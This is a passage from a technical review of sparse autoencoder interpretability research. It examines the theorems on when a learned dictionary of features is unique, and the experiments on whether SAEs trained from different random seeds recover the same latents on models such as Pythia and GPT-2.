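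If feature activations can't be negative, fewer dependencies break uniqueness. The difference between two non-negative k-sparse codes has at most k positive and at most k negative entries, so only a dependency within both limits can give two such codes for the same activation vector. The only dependency in the plane example has coefficients (1, 1, 1). Its three positive entries exceed the limit for k = 2, so non-negative two-sparse codes are unique, although the spark of 3 guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. If negative values were allowed, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) would give the same activation vector.

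Two opposite latents cancel when added with coefficients (1, 1). The pair causes no ambiguity when k = 1, but when k ≥ 2, strengths of (3, 2) and (1, 0) give the same result. This may rarely matter, because an SAE that activated both would use one more latent than it needs. Excluding the ambiguity still requires an extra assumption, such as always choosing the code with the fewest active latents.

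### When the data determine the dictionary

Even when every input has a unique code in one dictionary, a different dictionary can fit equally well, as with the sidewalks and trees that always occur together. If the data also include trees beside benches, those inputs lie in a second plane, which meets the plane of sidewalks and trees along the tree direction. The general theorems extend this idea to larger k. Enough inputs determine the k-dimensional subspace that each set of k atoms spans, and the intersections of these subspaces determine the atoms.

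Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) required the dictionary to have a spark above 2k and the data to include at least k + 1 inputs for every possible set of k active atoms. Inputs with the same active atoms had to span the same subspace as those atoms, and k + 1 inputs with different active atoms could not all fall in one k-dimensional subspace. They imposed the same conditions on any rival dictionary. Cohen and Gillis object that the condition on inputs with different active atoms comes close to assuming uniqueness.

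In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) dropped all conditions on the rival dictionary except that it has the same size and uses k-sparse codes. Write C(M, k) for the number of ways to choose k atoms from M. If the data contain k × C(M, k) inputs for each active set, the rival must represent at least k of them with a single one of its own active sets, since it has only C(M, k). Those k inputs are linearly independent, so that active set and the original one span the same subspace. This needs k × C(M, k)² inputs in total. If the strengths are drawn at random, k + 1 inputs per active set are enough with probability one.

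For M = 16,384 and k = 64, there are C(M, k), or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible combinations of active features, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors. No collection of text could contain every combination even once, and most combinations would make no sense.

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data need far fewer combinations. A collection of active sets is sufficient if each atom is the only one common to all the sets that contain it, every atom appears in the same number of sets, and the atoms in any two sets are together linearly independent. For example, if k = 128 and 16,384 atoms are arranged in a 128-by-128 grid, the 256 active sets given by the rows and columns are sufficient, because each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. The theorem also allows for noise, and the errors in the recovered directions are then at most proportional to the reconstruction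 error.

The proof still requires an astronomical number of inputs for each active set, more than (k − 1) × C(M, k), because it again relies on the rival running out of active sets. Garfinkle and Hillar report that a small fraction of that number was enough in small simulations. Their guarantee also weakens quickly if the learned dictionary is too large. If each atom appears in r active sets, every surplus latent removes r − 1 atoms from the guarantee. With r = 64 and 16,384 atoms, about 260 surplus latents would leave no atoms guaranteed.

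Whether a sparse dictionary is unique depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as how many there are. Cohen and Gillis give an example with three atoms in three dimensions, two active at a time, so each input lies in one of three planes. Nine inputs with three in each plane can have two different exact decompositions, which contradicts an earlier published theorem. If the planes instead contain four, three and two of the nine inputs, there can be only one decomposition.

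### Allowing different sizes and sparsity levels

Someone training an SAE knows neither the number of atoms nor how many are active at once, so a useful theorem should also cover rivals that differ in both. The first theorem of Peng and colleagues does this. They assume that activations are exactly f(x) = Az(x), with M atoms, at most K of them active at a time, and no negative strengths. Every dictionary in the comparison must also satisfy the lower half of the isometry property, ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every 2k-sparse v, where k is that dictionary's own sparsity level. They call a rival efficient if at least one of these is true:

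- it has M directions and k = K;
- it has k < K, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than M directions and k < 2K.

By the theorem, if the strengths are "K-rich", the only efficient dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly is A itself, apart from the order of its directions. No exact dictionary can have a lower sparsity level than A, and one with fewer directions than A must sometimes use at least twice as many of them.

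Strengths are K-rich if, for every set of K atoms, the combinations of strengths that occur don't fit into any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. When K = 2, this means no finite number of lines through the origin contains them all. In the toy network of colours and shapes, blue and square always have strength 1, so one line contains their only combination and the theorem doesn't exclude a "blue square" latent. Any finite set of inputs fails the condition when K is 2 or more, because one line per input is enough to contain every combination. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised network with infinitely many possible inputs, in which any K atoms can occur together.

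The proof uses the fact that a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can't cover a higher-dimensional one. Inputs that use a given set of K atoms range over a whole K-dimensional subspace, and the rival dictionary has only finitely many active sets, so one of them must span that subspace by itself. This takes at least K directions, which rules out k < K. If k = K, the subspaces coincide and their intersections give the atoms, as before. This step doesn't depend on the rival's size, so a larger dictionary with k = K would have to contain every atom and leave its surplus directions unused.

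To rule out smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the directions in the rival dictionary needed to write it. Any n atoms, for n up to 2K, are linearly independent, so together they link to at least n rival directions. Any K atoms fit within one of the rival's active sets, so together they link to fewer than 2K. From these two facts, Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms satisfy Hall's condition, the classical test for whether every member of one group can be paired with a different member of another. Each atom can therefore be paired with its own rival direction, so the rival has at least M directions.

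They also prove a stronger bound that holds for almost every choice of atoms. A rival dictionary with M′ directions, where d < M′ < M, needs a sparsity level of at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M. If a network had M = 16,384 atoms in d = 768 dimensions, a dictionary 20% smaller would need at least 155 active latents on some inputs, even if the original atoms needed only 10.

None of this covers dictionaries with at least M directions and k above K, which result from choosing a large dictionary and setting k too high. Bal's SAEs with k = 13 were of this kind. They reconstructed better than those with k = 4 but lost the planted features. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem, the recovery principle, for undersized dictionaries that only approximate the activations.

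### Dictionaries that agree while their codes differ

Nelson and colleagues treat codes and dictionaries separately, in both theory and experiments. They prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous k-sparse encoder has a competitor that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents. To build this dictionary, they place all its directions in a k-dimensional space and give one plane in that space two different pairs of directions, so each vector in the plane has two codes. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 3. The theorem shows that two SAEs could share a dictionary and still produce different codes. But it covers only one specially built dictionary, so they overstate the result in the abstract when they present the theory as showing that SAEs in general are highly unstable.

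A second theorem gives conditions under which both dictionary and codes are nearly unique. The ordinary isometry property covers every set of 2k latents, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for the combined set of latents active on any two inputs. For each latent, there must also be two inputs that share that latent and no other, and the latents' strengths must vary freely enough within each active set. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct every input to within a small enough ε, their directions and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero with ε. While checking the proof by computer, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

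The experiments testing these ideas used SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40, trained from different seeds. The training data were synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and real activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. The four designs compared included AbsTopK, which keeps the k activations that are largest in absolute value, so latents can be negative. They also included the iSAE, which adds a penalty that encourages the isometry property on observed sets, and the iSAE-ME, which keeps this penalty and replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

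In the table, direction similarity is the mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either. For the last column, Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds the code one latent at a time.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Direction similarity | Code overlap | Code overlap with search |
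|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
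| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

AbsTopK on synthetic data is the clearest case of SAEs learning similar dictionaries but producing different codes. The directions have a mean cosine of 0.935, yet the two SAEs share only about 26 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. Computing the codes by search, with the same dictionaries, raises the overlap to 0.914, so the single-pass encoder caused the disagreement. The five-step encoder removes almost all of it, and still reached an overlap of 0.873 when the planted directions were clustered rather than uniformly random.

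The poor TopK scores on synthetic data are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the planted strengths are negative and TopK latents can't be negative. A TopK SAE would therefore need 8,192 latents to do what AbsTopK does with 4,096.

On the real networks the improvements mostly disappear. Two TopK SAEs for Pythia share about 23 of 40 active latents, and allowing negative activations raises that to about 31. The isometry penalty increases overlap on DINOv2 but reduces it on Pythia. Codes found by search now agree less than codes from the encoders, which Nelson and colleagues take as a sign that a dictionary can be stable without being well conditioned. But the search is greedy, so a small difference between two dictionaries could make it choose different latents. In both networks the five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and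 colleagues suspect that optimisation is the difficulty.

Their theorem doesn't predict agreement in these experiments, because the errors are much too large. With k = 40, the theorem requires the error on every input to be below about 0.7% of the activation's length, even for a perfect isometry (δ = 0). A squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1 corresponds to an error of about 41%.

Their isometry score can also look good when the theorem's condition fails. For the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input, it sums each latent's squared cosines with the other 79, then averages those sums. Random directions would score about 79/768, or 0.10. The TopK SAE for Pythia scores 0.183 and the iSAE 0.114, nearly as low as random directions. But the theorem depends on the worst case, and two latents with a cosine of 0.95 would make δ at least 0.95 while adding only 0.02 to the average.

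### Whether training finds the unique dictionary

A dictionary can be unique and still be hard to find, particularly with an encoder that makes a single pass. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) uses a round-trip condition for TopK SAEs, under which decoding a code and then encoding the result returns the same code. If this holds for every k-sparse code, each reconstruction comes from only one such code.

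However, an ordinary TopK SAE with more latents (M) than dimensions (d) can't satisfy the condition for every code when k is 2 or more. For the encoder to return every pair of strengths unchanged, each latent's encoder row must have an inner product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the other latent's. If this holds for all pairs, W_enc W_dec is the M × M identity, which has rank M, but the rank of this product can be at most d, which is less than M. The SAE in the plane example fails because it returns (1.5, 0, 0) for (2, 1, 0). The condition can still hold for the codes that real inputs produce, and a researcher can test this by feeding reconstructions back into the encoder. Passing this test would show that no two of those codes share a reconstruction, but it would not rule out a rival dictionary.

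The encoder does return the correct activations when only one feature is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, as the features become extremely sparse, the true directions are the unique optimum for an SAE of the right size, provided that no two directions have a positive cosine. The three directions in the plane meet this requirement, and if feature 1 is active alone with strength 2, the encoder correctly returns (2, 0, 0). However, at most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet the requirement, which is 1,536 for GPT-2 small, far below the usual dictionary sizes.

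Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that their training algorithm recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model. In that model, the data are sparse, non-negative combinations of unknown features, possibly more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires at a suitable rate. This result is stronger than uniqueness because it shows that a practical procedure finds the features. For real language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they used an improved variant that divides the latents into groups. They report that it gives more consistent features across runs than TopK, but a real model's activations may not follow the statistical model on which the proof depends.

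### Checking the conditions on a trained SAE

A researcher can apply the conditions in the theorems of Garfinkle and Hillar and of Nelson and colleagues to the learned dictionary and codes, without knowing the true atoms. Computing coherence takes one matrix multiplication. Checking the isometry property on observed sets takes a small eigenvalue calculation for each pair of inputs, and reporting the worst value found would be more informative than reporting the average. A researcher can search the codes to check whether each latent is the only one shared by some pair of inputs. If one latent is active on every input, all the others fail this condition. The full spark and isometry conditions are infeasible to check in general, although one pair of nearly identical dictionary columns is enough to show that the isometry is poor. All these conditions are sufficient, but Garfinkle and Hillar leave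 open which are necessary, so a dictionary that fails them may still be unique.

Imperfect reconstruction is the most obvious failure. With an error of 41% of the activation's length and a moderately good isometry (δ = 0.5), the bound 2ε/√(1 − δ) allows two codes to differ by 1.16 times the activation's length, which is roughly the length of a whole code. The guarantee then barely constrains the codes, even if both SAEs have exactly the same dictionary.

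Hierarchy causes a different problem, one that remains even with perfect reconstruction. Suppose the feature "dog" is active only when "animal" is. Any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal", so "dog" is never the only feature they have in common. Peng and colleagues give an identity that shows the consequence. Write z₁ and a₁ for the strength and direction of "animal", and z₂ and a₂ for those of "dog". For any λ of zero or more,

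z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

Both sides have the same number of active features, each active on the same inputs, but the direction for "dog" has changed. If the original directions are at right angles, the old and new "dog" directions have a cosine of 0.71 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 2. Two SAEs could therefore agree exactly on which inputs contain dogs while their "dog" directions fail to match at a cosine threshold of 0.7. An L1 penalty would break the tie in favour of the wrong dictionary, because mixing some of "animal" into "dog" lets the SAE lower the strength of "animal".

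If an SAE satisfied every condition, the theorems would show that its dictionary was the only one of a certain kind, such as those with a given size and sparsity level. The theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Peng and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't prove atoms exist, and add that its conclusion is so strong that one might take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

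The unique dictionary may also consist of the wrong units. In the toy network, every colour and shape has strength 1, so there are only nine activation vectors, one for each coloured shape. With k = 1 and nine latents, each latent has to point along one of those vectors, so the dictionary of compounds is unique. With k = 2 and six latents, the dictionary of colours and shapes is not unique, because adding any fixed vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged. If the strengths varied independently, the dictionary of colours and shapes would be unique, and the nine compounds could no longer reconstruct the activations exactly.

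## Agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The uniqueness theorems assume ideal data and perfect training. A more direct check is to train the same kind of SAE several times from different random seeds and see whether the same latents appear each time.

### Running the test

The researcher chooses a network, a layer, a body of text, an SAE design, a dictionary size and a sparsity level, then trains two or more SAEs that differ only in their seed. The researcher then matches latents across the SAEs and reports the share that recur.

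Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, also fed every SAE the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the starting weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they point out that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match.

A test of agreement between seeds needs runs that start from different weights. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports two training runs on the vision-language model PaliGemma 2 in which latents with the same index had a mean cosine of 0.93. For more than 99.5% of latents, the best match in the other run was at the same index. The order of latents is arbitrary, so if the runs had started independently, only about one in 16,384 latents (the size of the dictionary) should have matched this way. Both runs almost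 certainly began from the same dictionary, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent runs converge.

### Why reported agreement ranges from 1% to 80%

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Under their strict matching rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared about 30%.

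They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no match. So latents differ greatly in how reliably they reappear across seeds, which the average match rate doesn't show.

An unmatched latent can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 87% accuracy which texts activated it. Its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. Latents found in more of the SAEs had better explanations on average, but any single run seems to miss some latents that a person would want to know about.

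The fraction of latents shared across seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, partly because they measured something else. Their score is the mean absolute cosine of the decoder directions after one-to-one matching, which Nelson and colleagues also used for directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents matched, because the same average can come from different sets of cosines. If every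 pair had a cosine of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7, but if half had 0.95 and half had 0.65, only half would pass.

Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type of SAE to maximise this score, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve rather than what a typical SAE gives. Agreement was still substantial, and in one comparison 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58. Their ranking of SAE types is harder to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's, because TopK SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs. Many latents in the L1 SAEs fired rarely and matched poorly, which lowered the mean, but it's unclear whether that explains the whole reversal.

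*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which studies how setting some of a network's weights to zero affects SAE latents, reports the lowest agreement. When SAEs were trained on the same network from different seeds, between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This matching rule ignores the encoder, so strictness doesn't explain the low figures. The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation.

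| Study | Network and latents | Training tokens | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 8 billion | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | 500 million | Mean absolute decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 1 billion | Nearest decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
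| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma and Llama models, 8 per dimension | 1.5 million | Mutual nearest neighbours, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 1.1–3.9% |

The rows don't measure one quantity, so the spread isn't evidence that some networks have more canonical features than others.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* supports the training-data explanation. It compares SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, for each of three language models. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same model, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so stopping training when reconstruction levels off would be too early to get stable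 latents. These runs differ in data rather than seed. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs shared an initialization. Agreement between SAEs with independent initializations might be even lower.

The pruning study inadvertently shows how much an SAE's initial weights matter. An SAE trained on the intact Gemma 3 1B and one trained on a copy with 30% of its weights removed shared 52% or 67% of their latents, depending on the pruning method. Two SAEs trained on the same intact network from different seeds shared about 3%. Borobia and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But pruning a network shouldn't make two dictionaries more alike than leaving it intact. They used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons across networks, so the most likely explanation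 is that the SAEs for the intact and pruned networks started from the same weights and hadn't moved far from them.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

If only two SAEs are compared, a latent that reappears in half of all runs can look perfectly reliable because it happens to have a match in the other SAE. To avoid this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its latents as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match.

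They called a latent unstable if this probability was at most 0.05 and stable if it was at least 0.95. With 95 other SAEs to compare against, an unstable latent has a match in at most 4 of them and a stable one in at least 91. An unreliable latent seldom meets the stable threshold by chance. A latent with a true match probability of 0.9 would reach 91 matches about 3% of the time, but with only two comparisons it would match in both 81% of the time.

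The mean probability was about 0.75, but latents clustered towards the two ends, with roughly 52% stable and 10% unstable. According to automatic explanations, unstable latents often respond to fragments of spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable latents more often respond to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could sort latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

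To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off N stable latents or 4N unstable ones, drawn at random. They used more unstable latents because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. With four times as many latents, the unstable set fires about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing it still changed the reconstruction only slightly. When they put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2, next-token prediction worsened much less than when they removed the stable set.

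Training rewards reconstruction, so every run tends to find the directions that contribute most to it, whether or not those directions are atoms. Stability across seeds therefore doesn't establish that the stable latents are the real features and the rest are not. Stable latents also fire more strongly at the top of their range, and the masking experiment matched the stable and unstable groups only roughly, by how often they fire.

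As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Lack of data therefore explains some of the disagreement, but apparently not all of it.

Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. The next table compares SAEs with 16,384 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels.

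| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents and the worst reconstruction, but greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction. In the last row, JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, yet a third as many of its latents are unstable. At least some of the instability in TopK SAEs therefore comes from TopK and not from GPT-2.

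The effect of dictionary size varied. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share in layer 4 of GPT-2 from 22% to 9%, but raised it in layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6% to 47%. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less therefore doesn't hold everywhere, at least under this looser matching rule.

### Different directions in a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested whether unstable latents occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change. They measured effective rank, which is the number of dimensions a set of directions spreads over, with little weight given to dimensions it barely uses. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main axes of one SAE's unstable latents also fitted another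 SAE's unstable latents well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about as well on a different run.

They infer that much of the disagreement comes from SAEs learning different directions within a shared subspace, as happened with the 20 features they planted in one plane. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from GPT-2 is much less specific than the synthetic example. A region covering 65% of 768 dimensions has about 500 dimensions, and a random direction would on average have 65% of its squared length inside it. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the runs agree on a broad region, but not that they agree on subspaces as small as a plane.

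*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that starting weights and regularisation will determine whether runs agree on individual directions in these regions, but will matter less for whether they agree on the regions themselves. The prediction rests on an analogy with linear autoencoders, whose optimal solutions all share one subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the hidden directions in the synthetic case. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were closer to the planted features than the SAE's own latents were. The unstable latents had differed between seeds even though there were real features to find. This procedure requires the number of hidden features in advance, which nobody knows for a real network.

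### Which latents fail to return

Rare latents agree least across seeds. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.51 between matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 between those that fired more than about 27,000 times. Their experiments with planted features may explain the difference. When the dictionary was too small for all the features, frequent groups of features received more than their proportionate share of the latents, which left too few for rare groups. The lower agreement among rare latents also fits the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which a dictionary recovers the most frequent atoms first.

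Lim and colleagues found that frequency was a weak predictor of whether a latent recurs across seeds. They trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M and tried to predict, from measurements on one SAE, which of its latents were stable, meaning they had a match in both of the others. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Frequency scored 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

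The two results are compatible because firing frequency seems to affect agreement mainly among rare latents. Lim and colleagues left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' data, the two groups of latents with the lowest mean cosines, 0.51 and 0.74, fired less often than that. Above the cut-off, the mean cosine rises only from about 0.84 to 0.96 as frequency increases.

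The best single predictor was crowding, the mean cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It scored 0.82, and all six measurements together scored 0.87. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often across seeds, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every seed to produce the isolated directions, and crowded regions to allow different choices.

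A crowded latent might match whatever happens to be nearby, so Lim and colleagues compared activations. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that crowding reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. This doesn't refute the shared-region account of unstable latents, because crowding describes a latent's immediate neighbourhood, while effective rank describes how a whole set spreads out.

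Sparsity had the largest effect in their experiments. With 8,192 latents, 64% were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest k at which the spark condition can guarantee unique codes.

A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.83 for one fitted directly to that model. It scored 0.77 on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements. Someone with a single trained SAE can therefore get a rough idea of which latents to distrust without training others.

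### SAEs built to agree

Several groups have modified SAEs to make separate training runs agree. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of activation vectors from the data, which keeps the directions from lying far from the data. This made dictionaries for vision models more stable, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on text.

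*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gave the latents a fixed order. During training, the SAE often has to reconstruct its input with only the first few latents, which pushes the most useful ones to the front. In a toy model with 100 planted features, the mean cosine similarity with the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs. On Gemma-2 2B, agreement between seeds improved only for latents early in the order. Averaged over the whole dictionary, agreement was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs, a related design that orders latents only in groups.

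Matching already ignores order, so fixing the order can't by itself raise a score based on matching, and any gain must come from a change in the directions. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that their objective recovers the true dictionary, in the right order, whenever the spark exceeds 2k and the strengths aren't negative, but this can't be right in general. In one counterexample, two features 45 degrees apart are equally common, never occur together and always have strength 1. The SAE has two latents with k = 1, and training uses both latents half the time and only the first the other half. The true dictionary makes no error with both latents but misses half the inputs completely with one, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the first latent instead points midway between the two features and handles every input, the error is sin²(22.5°), or about 0.15, whether training uses one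 latent or both, so this blend does better on the objective than the true dictionary.

Jedryszek and Crook also raised agreement with a weight penalty, but the penalty eliminated most of the latents. They didn't test whether ordinary SAEs with as few latents would agree equally well across seeds.

To build a stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probability and briefly trained the result. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had similar benchmark scores. During training, however, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Those directions must help with reconstruction, so they aren't just products of the random seed.

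Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried to remove a possible cause of the disagreement. They suspected that the single-pass encoder produces poor codes, which make the dictionary worse because training adjusts each direction according to those codes. Their method replaces the encoder with a search for a good code for each input, then re-estimates the strengths of the chosen latents without the sparsity penalty. It also discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. In 16 synthetic settings, it recovered the planted dictionary almost perfectly, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. On real vision and language models, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for activations than the average of six types of SAE. However, better codes don't guarantee higher agreement, since the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues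 improved reconstruction on real networks but lowered agreement.

### When higher agreement is evidence about the network

Any constraint that leaves fewer possible solutions can raise agreement between runs. For example, if a network stores something in a plane with no preferred axes, a rule that always picks the same two axes would make every run agree, but that agreement would come from the rule rather than the network.

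In Choi and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions, and 0.99 for the activations, across the methods and settings they tried. But every dataset had a true dictionary to recover, so these correlations don't show how often SAEs agree when there isn't one.

SAEs from different runs can also match each other either less or more closely than they match the true features. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with 160 latents and 80 planted features scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against each other, because the surplus latents differed from run to run. In the toy model of Wang and colleagues, ordinary SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.57 with each other and 0.48 with the truth, so they partly shared the same mistakes. In Song and colleagues' main comparison, the L1 SAEs' recovery score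 of 0.63 may be close to what chance would give. The task was to recover 16 features in eight dimensions, where random directions have nearest neighbours with a mean absolute cosine of about 0.68, although one-to-one matching would lower this somewhat.

A constrained SAE therefore needs controls that an ordinary one doesn't. The researcher can apply the same constraint to a network with random weights to see how much agreement it produces when the network has learned nothing. A test with planted features that violate the constraint would show whether it makes runs agree on the wrong features. The ordinary SAE used for comparison should have the same number of live latents and explain as much variance, because otherwise the gain in agreement may come from using a smaller or less accurate dictionary. Finding the same directions with two unrelated constraints would be even more persuasive. For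 example, if the pooled latents of Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents found by searching for each code, the match would be hard to attribute to either method alone.

Suppose an SAE passed all of these controls, and every one of its latents returned in 95 further runs with a cosine near 1 and the same activations. Each latent's reappearance probability would then very likely be above 97%. We could conclude that, in practice, training reaches the same solution from any random start for that network, text, dictionary size and sparsity level. The latents would be unlikely to be arbitrary axes within a subspace, because nothing would make every run choose the same arbitrary axes.

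Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree fully and still be neither complete nor atomic. For example, if an SAE had a single latent, nearly every run would learn the direction that best reconstructs the activations by itself. The runs would agree almost perfectly, but that direction would be a blend of many features.

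## Single directions or subspaces as the units

If a network's units are small subspaces without preferred axes, the axes an SAE learns within them depend on the training run. Two SAEs can then learn the same subspace without sharing any of the directions in it.

### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a network places the days of the week in order around the unit circle in a plane, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51.4, and so on. An SAE with non-negative strengths needs at least three directions to reach the whole circle. One seed might produce latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300.

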